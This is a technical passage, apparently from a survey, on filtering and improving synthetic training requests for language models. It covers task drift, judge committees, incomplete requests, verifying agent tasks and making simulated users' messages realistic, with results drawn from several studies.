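To check how reliable the committee was, one researcher labelled 100 of the 927 hard cases, seeing only the fields and the query, and found 25 faulty. Six of these omitted a search radius, and nine omitted another requirement, most often the sort order. Nine more changed a value, including five that reversed it, and one had an ambiguous number.

The committee had flagged 40 of the 100. It caught 24 of the 25 faulty queries, but the other 16 that it flagged were good. Its precision (the share of flagged queries that are faulty) and its recall (the share of faulty queries that it flags) were

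$$\text{precision} = \frac{24}{40} = 0.60, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

If a developer deleted every query the committee flagged, 60 would remain, and only one of those would be faulty. The deletions would also remove 16 of the 75 good queries, or 21%.

If the researcher's labels are right, the committee's 37.2% is also too high. A quarter of the hard cases would be unfaithful, or between 18% and 34% allowing for sample size.

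The human labels also contained mistakes. At first they matched the committee's in 72 cases. The researcher then rechecked the 16 cases where all three judges had disagreed with the human label and corrected 11 mistakes, such as an overlooked reversal, which raised the agreement to 83 cases. The researcher didn't recheck the other cases, so the final figure probably overstates the committee's accuracy a little.

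| Judge | Flagged | Faulty queries caught, out of 25 | Good queries lost, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 24 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43 | 24 | 19 |
| Majority of the three | 40 | 24 | 16 |

Claude Opus 4.7 alone would have kept nine more good queries here than the committee of three judges did, and let through only one more faulty one. GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other so often that they regularly outvoted it. Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes, so it makes sense to check a few judges against human labels before paying for three.

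Precision would be worse on ordinary data, where faults are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 queries were faulty and the committee made errors at the same rates, it would catch 48 of the 50 but also delete about 203 good queries, so fewer than one in five deleted queries would be faulty. The committee would probably delete fewer good queries in practice, because most queries are easier to judge than ones on which 30 parser attempts failed.

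The judges' instructions allowed "low mileage" for a limit of 40,000 miles and "Japanese car" for a Honda. A human salesperson would accept both, but a parser can't get 40,000 from "low mileage", so a query can pass this check and still be a bad example for training a parser. The looser standard is fine for a general assistant, where no exact label depends on the wording.

### Recovering the task and comparing it

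A judge that sees both the intended task and the instruction may read the task into the instruction's wording. One way to avoid this is to show a model only the instruction, have it infer the task, and compare its answer with the intended task.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, apply this idea to the step from instruction to response. A model writes several solutions to a maths, science or programming question, then infers the question from each solution. If the inferred question differs from the real one, the solution probably answers a different question. Solutions that pass are then checked for factual accuracy and for correctness, and every vote at every stage must be favourable.

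Unanimity makes this filter very strict. Suppose a good solution has a 95% chance of getting through any single vote, and the votes are independent. With three stages and $v$ votes at each, its chance of surviving is

$$0.95^{3v}$$

which is 86% for one vote per stage and 46% for five. With eight good solutions to the same question, though, the chance that at least one survives five votes per stage is over 99%. This agrees with what Lee and Liang found. Strict filtering worked best when they generated many candidates, and with few candidates it could leave too little to train on. In maths, eight candidates and five votes raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on two competition tests by 10.0 and 6.7 points. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse than it had been before. The checks for facts and correctness share the credit, so these gains don't measure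 the recovery step alone.

A developer could use the same method on a persona-and-motivation dataset by asking a second model who probably sent an instruction and what they need. For the creative agency instruction, the model would probably describe a manager, but the persona in the record is a new employee. For the storyboard instruction, it would have to guess the platform. Asking the model to list its guesses separately helps, because a model that guesses well may otherwise fill a gap without anyone noticing.

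Some mismatches will be harmless. A model might infer from the published request for a child's health plan that the user is a teacher, when the record lists a parent. The same plan would serve both, so there is no reason to delete the request.

### Checking field by field

Checking several small requirements is usually easier than judging whether two texts mean the same thing. Developers who generate questions for databases have worked on this problem a good deal, because each question must match a query in SQL, the standard database language. Running the SQL is a weak test because a query can run without errors and still answer a different question, as both *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025) and *SemanticAgent* (2026) point out.

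*FALCON* (2026) describes a filter that scores how well a question matches its SQL. The score gives 60% of the weight to whether the two refer to the same tables and columns and 40% to their overall similarity in meaning, with deductions for known kinds of corruption. The developers used this score to train a small model on more than 9,000 examples, half of which they had deliberately damaged. The score has a correlation of 0.70 with human judgements, which is good enough for ranking candidates, but a developer would still want people to check borderline cases. Damaging good examples is an easy way to get training data for a filter, although the filter may then miss faults that nobody thought to imitate.

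Different kinds of checks can also run in sequence. *DCMM-SQL* (2025) combines several prompted models, an ordinary classifier and a language model fine-tuned for checking. Because their methods differ, such checkers may miss fewer of the same errors than three similar chat models would.

A pipeline can regenerate a faulty instruction instead of deleting it. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites questions with known answers into connected, multi-step tasks. A verifier checks four things, including whether each original answer is still correct and whether the text reveals a later answer. If any check fails, the generator tries again, and the pipeline drops the task after three failed attempts. Retrying is useful when the generator tends to lose the difficult requirements, because deletion alone would leave a dataset of easy requests.

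Requests to an assistant don't come with tables and columns, but before the generator writes a request, a developer can have it list the details the request must keep. For the father whose son is on the Xbox, the list would include the boy's age, the hours he spends alone and the failed attempt to ban the console. A judge can then answer a yes-or-no question about each detail. The list should be short, because if it includes every detail in the persona, the filter will favour requests that repeat them all.

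### Filtering instructions for speech

The most direct evidence on whether filtering drift improves a trained model comes from speech synthesis. In *Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering*, Geng, Mao and colleagues (2026) worked with a system that reads text aloud in a style described in ordinary words. A language model wrote the instructions from the recordings' labels for accent, emotion, gender and speaking style. The researchers checked 400 instructions written freely and 400 written under constraints that fixed the speaker's viewpoint and the sentence pattern, and required every label to appear.

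The invented examples in this table are for a recording labeled "elderly" and "anxious". A faithful instruction would be "Read this like an anxious old woman."

| Type of drift | Example | Free | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the line instead of describing how to say it | "Oh no, I've left the stove on!" | 18.3% | 7.1% |
| Takes on the role instead of giving an instruction | "I'm an old woman and I worry about everything." | 12.7% | 4.5% |
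| Changes a label | "Read this like a cheerful old woman." | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Total | | 40.4% | 15.4% |

Better instructions to the generator thus removed more than half of the drift before any filtering. To filter out the rest, Geng and colleagues used a judge from a different model family, which gave a confidence score based on the labels and the instruction. They discarded instructions with low scores and used repeated votes to decide borderline cases. A human check afterwards found roughly 5% drift.

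They then trained the speech system on the different sets. They used another model to judge, from the audio, how often the speech followed the instruction.

| Training instructions | Drift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.5% |
| Free, unfiltered | 40.4% | 51.0% |
| Constrained, unfiltered | 15.4% | 48.9% |
| Constrained, filtered | About 5% | 56.4% |

Accuracy fell by 2.1 points when drift fell from 40.4% to 15.4%, so the results don't support the "monotonic pattern" that Geng and colleagues describe, in which accuracy rises as drift falls. The constrained set also had more varied wording and extra examples for pitch, speed and volume, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of drift in either direction. A difference that small may also be noise.

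The last two rows are a better test because they differ only in the filter. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points even though the filtered set was smaller. This is good evidence for filtering in a task where every instruction has to match a recording, but weaker evidence for general assistants, whose instructions have no such fixed counterpart. Training on the free rewrites still improved the system a great deal compared with no training, even though two-fifths of them were faulty.

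The filter kept 61.5% of the instructions. If drift really fell from 15.4% to 5%, then out of every 100 instructions the filter removed about 12 faulty ones and 26 good ones. That is close to a third of the good instructions, a greater loss than the car-search committee caused.

A milder filter, the score threshold alone, did nearly as well. On one of the three tasks, describing how a line of dialogue should sound, accuracy was 57.3% without a filter, 63.8% with the threshold alone, and 65.4% with the threshold and the votes. The threshold alone kept 72.3% of the data. For speech instructions that cost almost nothing to generate, the stricter filter is worth using. If seed documents are scarce, as they often are in specialist fields, the threshold alone is probably the better choice.

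## Requests that lack the information needed to answer them

Because the generator has the page in its prompt, it can write a request that mentions "the second option" or a budget but omits details the assistant needs to answer it. Task drift removes some of these details, and others were never on the page.

### A cleaning package with no contents and no price

The clearest example is the request that Zhu and colleagues print alongside the home-care advertisement for Chrisel's Affordable Care, which cleans houses for elderly people around Suffield, Connecticut. The user, a family caregiver, wants a customised version of the basic package that meets a relative's "specific needs" and budget, with a cost-benefit analysis and an explanation of why that version is the most suitable.

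A good answer depends on at least five facts, and the instruction contains none of them.

| Missing fact | In the advertisement? | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What the basic package covers | No, the text breaks off before the list | The company |
| What it costs | No | The company |
| Which jobs the relative needs done | No | The caregiver |
| How much the relative can spend | No | The caregiver |
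| The town, for comparing local prices | Yes | Anyone who has read the page |

Copying excerpts from the advertisement, as the prompt requires, would have added only the town. The generator could have made the request answerable by inventing facts that the caregiver would know, as in this invented version:

> A cleaner has quoted my mom $130 a visit, twice a month, for floors, kitchen and bathroom. Laundry is $25 extra each time. She has $300 a month and bending over the washer hurts her back. Do we add the laundry or cut something else?

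This version omits the company's name, so it doesn't attribute made-up prices to a real business. It also contains a real problem, because two visits with laundry cost $310.

The quality filter was unlikely to catch the published request, because none of the judge's seven questions is about missing information. The closest one is whether the instruction asks for a specific output. This request does, since it asks for a cost-benefit analysis, which probably also helps it on the complexity question.

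### Invent, ask or decline

A model that answers the caregiver without the page can make up a price, ask for one, or say that it can't do the analysis. It can also give a conditional answer, such as a method for comparing quotes once the caregiver has them. The published record doesn't include the response, so readers can't tell which the model did.

Models often fail to detect that information is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, which search the web before answering, on queries with information left out. The agents sometimes stated an assumption or asked the user, but every agent most often answered without acknowledging the gap. Some of the gaps may have been small enough to guess correctly. Even so, a developer who has a model answer a million requests should expect confident answers to many of the incomplete ones.

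Training a model on responses that include details missing from the instruction, such as a price, could teach it to make them up.

There is little direct evidence of how much these requests harm training. In *SPARK*, which presents a pipeline for turning research papers into reasoning questions, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in several existing science datasets, more than 15% of the questions were not self-contained. They argue that this is enough to damage training severely, because it teaches models to "hallucinate missing variables". Models trained on those datasets did score lower on average than models trained on theirs, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, length and source, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of missing information. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about impossible computer tasks in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, also without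 testing it separately.

Research on fine-tuning gives some indirect support. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes findings that models struggle to learn new facts through fine-tuning, and that those fine-tuned on widely known facts tend to be more accurate than those fine-tuned on obscure ones. The prices of a small cleaning company in Connecticut are very obscure. Zhu and colleagues did not assess SynthQuestions for hallucination, and they warn that it may lead models to produce false content.

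### Incomplete requests worth keeping

Deleting every incomplete request would also be a mistake, because people regularly send them. They often leave out what seems obvious to them (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026). A caregiver with the company's brochure on the table could easily forget that the assistant can't see it.

The fault in such a training pair is in the response, and a developer can fix it by replacing the invented analysis with a question:

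> What does the basic package include, and how much were you quoted for it? It would also help to know which jobs your relative can't manage and roughly what they can spend each month.

Assistants seem to need practice with such requests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, estimates that clarification would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by about 8 when the context is.

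The data also needs complete requests with direct answers, because an assistant that questions everything is tiresome. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask for clarification, produced an agent that asked a question on 85.6% of vague requests and chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all requests, vague and clear. Other methods that asked about as often could be considerably worse at choosing when to ask, so it is worth measuring both.

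Deleting a detail from a complete request produces a matching incomplete one. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) uses 599 incomplete queries made by hand in this way, for example by cutting "in Pittsburgh" from a question about the weather. The paper uses them for testing, but the method would suit training data too, because the developer knows what is missing and can check that the response asks for it. People don't omit details at random, though, so a deletion is more realistic if it removes something the sender would take for granted, such as their city or phone model.

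A developer still has to decide which accidental gaps to keep. A reasonable test is whether the sender could have left out the same information. The caregiver could have forgotten to give the price, but probably wouldn't ask what "the passage" implies about cleaning.

### Banning phrases

References to an absent document are the easiest gaps to find, because they use a small set of phrases. Li and colleagues discard any question that matches one of 21 patterns for phrases such as "the authors", "the provided text" and "the text states". Running this check on a million instructions takes almost no compute.

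It also misses a lot, as Li and colleagues recognise. The home-care request contains none of these phrases, and neither does the question in the title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), even though it doesn't name the sport, the country or the year.

The patterns would also delete good requests from a general dataset. "The paper keeps jamming in my printer" contains "the paper", and someone who pastes in an article may well refer to "the article". It would be safer to check each match and keep the request if it includes the text it mentions.

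### Showing a judge only the request

A judge that is given only the instruction helps here, as it does with task drift. *PIXELRAG* (2026) includes a prompt for such a judge, which labels each question YES or NO. Questions about what is "listed in the table" get a NO, as does a question about "the goods yard" at a London and North Eastern Railway station, because the company had hundreds of stations. Questions that name all their key people, places and works get a YES, even if the names are obscure. *PIXELRAG* drops every question labeled NO from the training data.

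The home-care request would probably pass this test, since it names the company. PixelRAG looks up information, so its questions only have to make clear what to look for. *UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar standard for 1,600 questions about business documents. Annotators read only the question and assumed that the answerer had a large database of documents. The annotators rated 98.25% of the questions self-contained, and under their guidelines, a question about a named 2022 government report is acceptable.

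If an assistant can't search, a request must give it more than a name. A suitable judge would list the facts that a good answer depends on, then mark each one as stated in the request, common knowledge or missing. The home-care request would fail on every row of the table above. The judge should flag a missing fact only if it would change the answer. Otherwise, it will reject ordinary questions for omitting irrelevant details, such as the sender's age.

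Li and colleagues also had a model answer each question without seeing the paper, which they describe as a check that the question is self-contained. This is weak evidence, because models often answer incomplete questions anyway. In a stronger test, a judge then compared each answer with an outline of the paper's argument and rejected 15% of the pairs. Of those rejections, 8% were for questions that weren't self-contained and 66% were for answers that disagreed with the outline. Some of the wrong answers may also have come from incomplete questions, because a missing condition can change the result.

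This comparison requires a source that contains the answer, and the page behind a persona-and-motivation request often doesn't contain it. A developer could instead generate several answers to the same request and compare them. If the basic package costs $90 in one answer and $150 in another, the model is probably making up the price.

### How much a filter rejects

Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, give unusually full counts. They wanted models to learn a fixed collection of documents well enough to answer questions without looking anything up. Their pipeline produces the questions in five steps:

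1. A model lists things that the passage names explicitly, such as a method or a device. Expressions like "this method" don't count.
2. It decides which of six question types the passage can support, such as a comparison or an explanation of a mechanism.
3. It writes a question that includes one of the names and makes sense without the document.
4. A validator checks that the question is understandable alone, doesn't refer to the document, has a clear meaning and points towards an answer.
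5. A model answers the question from the passage.

The table shows what happened at the fourth step for their two collections, Common Corpus and the Chinese-language CCI.

| Collection | Questions generated | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 77,224 | 37,397 | 51.6% |
| CCI | 140,148 | 100,096 | 28.6% |

The generator's prompt required self-contained questions, yet the validator rejected more than a quarter of them in one collection and more than half in the other. The validator also rejected unclear questions and may have been too strict, so these figures don't measure how often information was missing. Kou and colleagues also caution against comparing the two collections, which they sampled differently. But the counts suggest that a rule in the generator's prompt, which is all SynthQuestions had, is a poor substitute for a separate check.

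The validator kept a question whenever its own output was unreadable, so 45 questions got through unchecked. That is harmless at this scale, but a developer should count these failures because a badly formatted judge prompt could let thousands through. Only one of the 26,509 pairs in the final datasets still contained a phrase such as "according to the text".

### Putting the missing text into the request

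Rewriting can fix a request that a filter would otherwise delete. Peng and colleagues had a model replace vague references with names, so that a question about revenue growth "shown in Figure 3" became one about the revenue growth of Company XYZ in 2024. The model also had to check that the original answer was still correct. The rewritten question is enough for a system that can search for the revenue data, but an assistant without search would need the data in the request.

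*AQuilt* (2025), a method for making specialist training data, goes further. Its prompt requires each question to contain the key information from its source text. Requests written this way are longer. The questions in Li and colleagues' dataset average 378 tokens, while the averages for the five datasets they compare it with range from 64 to 217. That length is realistic for a user who pastes in a contract or an error report, but less so for one who is supposed to be typing on a phone.

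A rewrite can also change the task. To prevent this, the rewriting prompt in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tells the model to keep the original intent and neither broaden nor narrow the question. If the page doesn't contain the missing fact, the developer has to invent it, pair the request with a clarifying question, or drop the request.

### Computer tasks that can't be done

For agents, the missing item may be a file or a program. Jung and colleagues generated tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A generated task may involve opening a quarterly report that doesn't exist, which wastes an expensive attempt. Limiting tasks to what is visible on the screen would avoid this but would also exclude files in folders and programs that aren't open.

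Their solution is to have the generator state what each task requires, then check those requirements before the agent starts:

1. The generator receives a screenshot and a list of the files, programs and browser tabs that the developers have set up.
2. It writes a goal with five yes-or-no requirements, such as whether `Q3.xlsx` is on the desktop and whether LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program, is installed.
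3. A judge checks each requirement against the screenshot and the setup list.
4. If all five hold, the agent attempts the task. If any fails, the generator sees the verdicts and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The check can only catch problems that the list of requirements covers. In Jung and colleagues' example, the goal is to add a chart of the revenue column to the quarterly report. The requirements they mention cover the file, the program and an unlocked screen, but not whether the spreadsheet has a revenue column. Kimi-K2.5 is also both the generator and the judge, so it may miss the same thing in both steps.

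Training on the resulting data raised the success rate of UI-TARS 7B, an open computer-use model, from 26.3% to 45.0% on OSWorld, a set of realistic desktop tasks. Jung and colleagues call the checking critical, but they ran the loop on only part of the data and didn't test its effect separately. They also filled the desktops with real spreadsheets and presentations, which may explain much of the gain.

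Another approach is to find the files before writing the task. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of some office work and has a model search the web for suitable documents. The model downloads promising files and inspects them, and the pipeline drops the work if it can't find enough material. The model writes the instruction only after this step, with access to the files. Claude Opus 4.5 then attempts each task, and a verifier compares the result with the marking criteria. If the result fails a criterion that the files don't support, the pipeline corrects the criterion, so the trained agent doesn't lose marks for omitting something it couldn't have known.

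## Requests that no real user would send

An instruction can keep to its task and contain everything needed to answer it, yet still be something no real user would send. The problem can be the task, the wording, or the mix of requests across a dataset.

Some requests have an implausible task, such as the thyroid researcher asking an assistant to redo the work in a paper they have just read. Some mechanically filled FineInstructions templates have the same problem. Other requests have an ordinary task but implausible wording. A parent might want a health plan for a child, but few parents would ask for a routine, a diet, a step-by-step guide and later adjustments in one tidy message. An implausible mix is visible only across many requests. A reader would accept any one request that starts with "How can I design", but if a third of the instructions in a dataset of a million start that way, the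 dataset is unrealistic.

Rewriting a request can fix its wording but can't give a pointless task a purpose. Correcting the mix of requests means changing which ones go into the dataset.

### Why chat models don't write like users

Developers train chat models to give complete, courteous, well-organised answers, and the models tend to write the same way when they play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) prompted several chat models to write users' opening messages, telling them to avoid wordiness and make the occasional typo. They ran 2,000 messages from each model through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. On average, Pangram gave real users' messages a 90% likelihood of being human-written, while no chat model's messages averaged more than about 3%.

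A bigger chat model isn't necessarily a better mimic. Naous and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here the $N$ tokens $x_i$ come from real users' messages, and a lower value means better prediction. After fine-tuning on such messages, a chat model with 1 billion parameters scored 18.45 and one with 8 billion scored 27.25. The base version of the larger model, fine-tuned the same way, scored between 7.42 and 14.92, depending on whether it also had a summary of what the user wanted. Chat training seems to make a model write less like users, and later fine-tuning only partly reverses this.

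Switching to another chat model may not help much either. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua compared people's replies to Reddit posts with replies by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to a different model, Qwen3-8B, as Qwen3-8B's own. The human replies covered a much wider range. Under one post about social media and politics, some people mocked the question or analysed how Reddit works, while the model's replies agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time. These were comments, not requests to an assistant, but a habit shared by different chat models could easily affect both.

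The generator's instructions can make requests even less realistic. Zhu and colleagues ask for difficult requests, which encourages extra deliverables, and requiring requests to be self-contained makes them longer. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) generated queries from the articles in Denmark's national encyclopedia, using a prompt that required self-contained queries and assigned each one a form, such as a comparison or a yes-or-no question. One generated query starts "Answer yes/no and briefly justify" and then asks whether impressionism differs fundamentally from earlier European styles, whereas a typical query from the encyclopedia's real users is "Human anatomy".

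Personas cause problems when the generator has the simulated user announce them. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had chat models play users in conversations with an assistant. Some had the persona "a human user", and others had one written for the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes". The researchers recorded mentions of personal facts, such as the user's age, health, family or plans, and compared their distribution with that in real conversations. In the table, a disclosure gap of 0 means the distributions match, and 100 means they don't overlap.

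| Model | Words per conversation, general persona | Words per conversation, task persona | Disclosure gap, general persona | Disclosure gap, task persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 524 | 49.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 2,102 | 58.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 412 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The task persona made every model wordier and widened every disclosure gap. With it, GPT-5.2 wrote 14 times as much as a real user. Keeping only the details that would change a good answer should help here too.

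### Shorter messages that still look synthetic

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, studied people who search for information through a conversation. Their simulated searcher averaged 37.5 words a message, compared with 12.8 in the real messages. They also trained classifiers to tell the two apart, and scored them by AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{simulated}}) > s(x_{\text{real}})\big)$$

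where $s$ is the classifier's score for how synthetic a message looks and the two messages are random picks. A classifier that separates them perfectly scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

| Method | Words per message | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 37.5 | 0.88 |
| One-line instruction to be brief | 9.6 | Above 0.9 |
| Real messages as examples in the prompt | 12.3 | 0.94 |
| Prompt revised automatically over several rounds | 11.0 | 0.85 |
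| Small model fine-tuned on real messages | 12.3 | 0.45 |

The scores come from more than one classifier, so small differences mean little. But no change to the prompt brought the AUC near 0.5, even when the average length was right.

Part of the explanation is that the short prompted messages weren't focused on what the user needed. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how much each message's words overlapped with a fully spelled-out version of the need. Real messages scored 0.56 and the fine-tuned model's scored 0.51, while the wordy default scored 0.23 and the brief prompt 0.19. The automatically revised prompt was too polite instead, producing polite phrases in 39% of messages, compared with 12% for real searchers.

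Three annotators also tried to identify the simulated searcher in 30 trials each. They identified the default version 28 to 30 times and the fine-tuned version 4 to 11 times. Guessing would have given about 15, so the annotators evidently saw some difference between the fine-tuned version and the real user, and took the simulation for the more human of the two. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead conclude that people can't tell them apart.

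The "real" messages in this study are a weak standard because the organisers of TREC iKAT, a research competition in conversational search, wrote them for the task. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned to write like the organisers.

Hussain and Nielbo put real queries from search logs into GPT-5.2's prompt as examples of style, but the queries it generated still averaged 21.5 words, compared with 7.0 for real ones. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the synthetic queries, once as keywords and once as natural questions.

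| | Real queries | GPT-5.2 | Keyword rewrites | Question rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Well formed | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |

The keyword rewrites are almost the right length on average, but they vary too little. Hardly any are single words or long questions, and nearly all use a style that real users chose less than half the time. People also tend to type short queries into an encyclopedia's search box, so an average of seven words is not a suitable target for a chat assistant. In Liu and colleagues' real chat conversations, user messages averaged roughly 21 words.

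Hussain and Nielbo studied how often the search system needs a language model to expand a query first. They report that expansion seemed necessary for over 90% of their synthetic queries but was needed for only 27.8% of real ones. This contrast looks overstated. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search found no documents, and their counts imply that the same measure would give between 21% and 38% for the synthetic sets. The synthetic queries did still exaggerate the benefit of expansion. The most effective form raised the share of queries with results by 14.2 percentage points for real users and by 32.9 points for the keyword rewrites.

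### Long, formal requests can be real

Deleting every long or polished request would be a crude way to make a dataset more lifelike. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) had people rank prompts on contested political topics by how likely it was that a real person had typed them. The guidelines listed casual language, typos and missing details as signs of a human author, and suspiciously well-formed text as a sign of an artificial prompt. They included a warning that these signs can mislead, because professionals write well-formed requests and artificial prompts can contain typos. This is advice to annotators, not a finding, but the Danish logs support it, since about one in 15 real queries had 16 words or more.

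In the study, three human annotators ranked the prompts in 120 sets by realism, with 1 the most realistic. Each set contained one prompt from a chat log, one made from a template, and one written by Claude Opus 4.8, which had 20 real prompts to work from. The average rank was 1.25 for the real prompts, 1.26 for the generated ones and 1.53 for the templated ones. The annotators agreed only weakly, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the near-tie between real and generated prompts mostly shows that people find realism hard to judge.

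Some of the generated prompts referred to "the war" without saying which one. People talk this way, but an assistant would have to guess which war they meant, and Chalkidis had to repair these prompts before using them.

### Learning the wording from real users

Including real requests in the prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but the results are mixed. Chalkidis's generated prompts did well, while Hussain and Nielbo's were three times too long and Zerhoudi and colleagues' were still easy for a classifier to spot. Chalkidis used a newer model with detailed instructions, which may have helped. Chalkidis's test was also easier to pass, because a person comparing individual prompts can miss a pattern that a classifier learns from a whole set. In SynthQuestions, the demonstrations are not typical of real requests.

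A more thorough remedy is to have a base model write the requests. The prompt is a long list of descriptions, each followed by the real request it describes, with a new description at the end. The model then tends to write a request in the same style. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program did this with Llama 3.1 405B. They also fine-tuned two other base models on descriptions paired with requests from WildChat, using 200,000 pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 20,000 for DeepSeek V3.1.

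Requests from all three were much harder to tell from real ones than requests from Claude Haiku 4.5, a chat model, even when Haiku's prompt included many real examples. The fine-tuned models followed the descriptions more closely. All three did worse on 45 requests to a coding agent, which differ from most of WildChat, and the prompted Llama model did poorly on them.

Naous and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model on WildChat users' messages. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, averaged 80% on Pangram's scale, not far below the 90% for people.

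A persona-and-motivation pipeline could split the work between two models. A chat model would read the page, choose a person and a reason for the request, and describe the request in a sentence. A model trained on real messages would then write the user's message from that description.

Models fine-tuned on real users' messages need checking because they tend to leave out details. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) had such a model hold conversations about set tasks. It conveyed 76% of the required details on average, and 59% when there were seven. The terse car searches similarly left out limits. Gul and colleagues also warn that such a model may repeat private information from the messages.

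### Classifiers as filters and as rewards

A classifier that separates real from synthetic requests can filter a finished dataset or reward a generator during training. Using it as a reward is riskier because the generator can learn the classifier's weaknesses.

Gul and colleagues used reinforcement learning, testing several rewards, to make their fine-tuned model cover more of each task without sounding less natural. A conversation passed their final test of naturalness if at least one of three detectors gave it a score of 50% or more for being human.

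| Reward for naturalness | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Language model scores the conversation from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Language model picks between it and a real one | 24.5% |
| Classifier trained once | 11.3% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Three of the four rewards gave worse results than using no reward. When the classifier was trained only once, the simulated user settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably fooled it, but the final detectors were harder to fool. Regularly retraining the classifier prevented this, and the finished model, UserLM-2.0, conveyed 88% of the details.

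The fine-tuned model had already passed 68.2% of the time before any reinforcement learning, so the successful reward mainly preserved its naturalness. The pass mark is also low. A detector trained specifically to recognise each model's conversations rated how human they seemed, out of 100. The fine-tuned model averaged 25.3 and UserLM-2.0 averaged 9.4, while real conversations scored 96.4.

Ordinary fine-tuning may be enough. After fine-tuning, Zerhoudi and colleagues ran four rounds of training on the outputs that a classifier rated most human, but the AUC barely moved from 0.45. The Anthropic fellows tried training a generator and a classifier against each other, but found this unstable and gave up on it.

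A classifier can also help diagnose what makes synthetic requests unrealistic. A developer can train a small one on equal numbers of real and synthetic requests, then read the synthetic ones that it identifies most confidently. The two sets should cover the same subjects, or the classifier may only learn that some subjects, such as thyroid nodules, are missing from the real requests.

### Starting from something a person asked

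Rewording a request that nobody needs doesn't make it realistic. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with real requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A model infers who might have sent each request, then writes a scenario and some background facts. A simulated user with this information works through the task with an agent, revealing the facts gradually.

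This resembles Zhu and colleagues' attribution step, except that the training data keeps the original need. Two people and GPT-5.5 checked 200 of the resulting scenarios and found that all of them had kept it.

Lv and colleagues also tried inventing the persona first, which in one case produced an estate agent with little knowledge of finance who wanted valuation ratios for a pharmaceutical share. When they worked back from a real request, they got a user whose job explained the question, a finance manager who was planning an acquisition through an Irish company and needed to compare taxes in Ireland, Singapore and Hong Kong.

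In a blind study, annotators read 16 transcripts from each of four sources and decided whether the user was a person or an AI.

| Source | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Real sessions | 75% |
| PersonaForge | 72% |
| PersonaForge without some of its behavioural detail | 66% |
| Persona invented first | 62% |

These percentages are consistent with 32 judgements per source. If that is the count, PersonaForge and the version with invented personas differ by only about three judgements. The annotators agreed no more often than expected by chance, and they mistook a quarter of the real sessions for AI. The study suggests that people can't easily spot these simulated users, but it is too small to show that one method is more realistic than another.

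### Comparing whole datasets

Checking requests one at a time can't show whether the overall mix is realistic. Liu and colleagues' framework, realsim, compares distributions instead. They collected 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, summarised the user's task in each, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. They then compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: message length, intent, feedback, emotion, readability and vocabulary, personal disclosure, knowledge, and errors.

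For dimensions with categories, such as intent, they used total variation distance. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of category $i$ in the real and simulated data, the distance is

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which they report on a scale of 0 to 100. The disclosure gaps in the earlier table are distances of this kind.

In conversations about job applications, for example, the method can show that GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, tended to ask how to improve a CV, while real users mostly told the assistant to write or edit one. Each simulated request is plausible, but an assistant trained on a dataset full of them would get too much practice giving advice and too little practice writing and editing.

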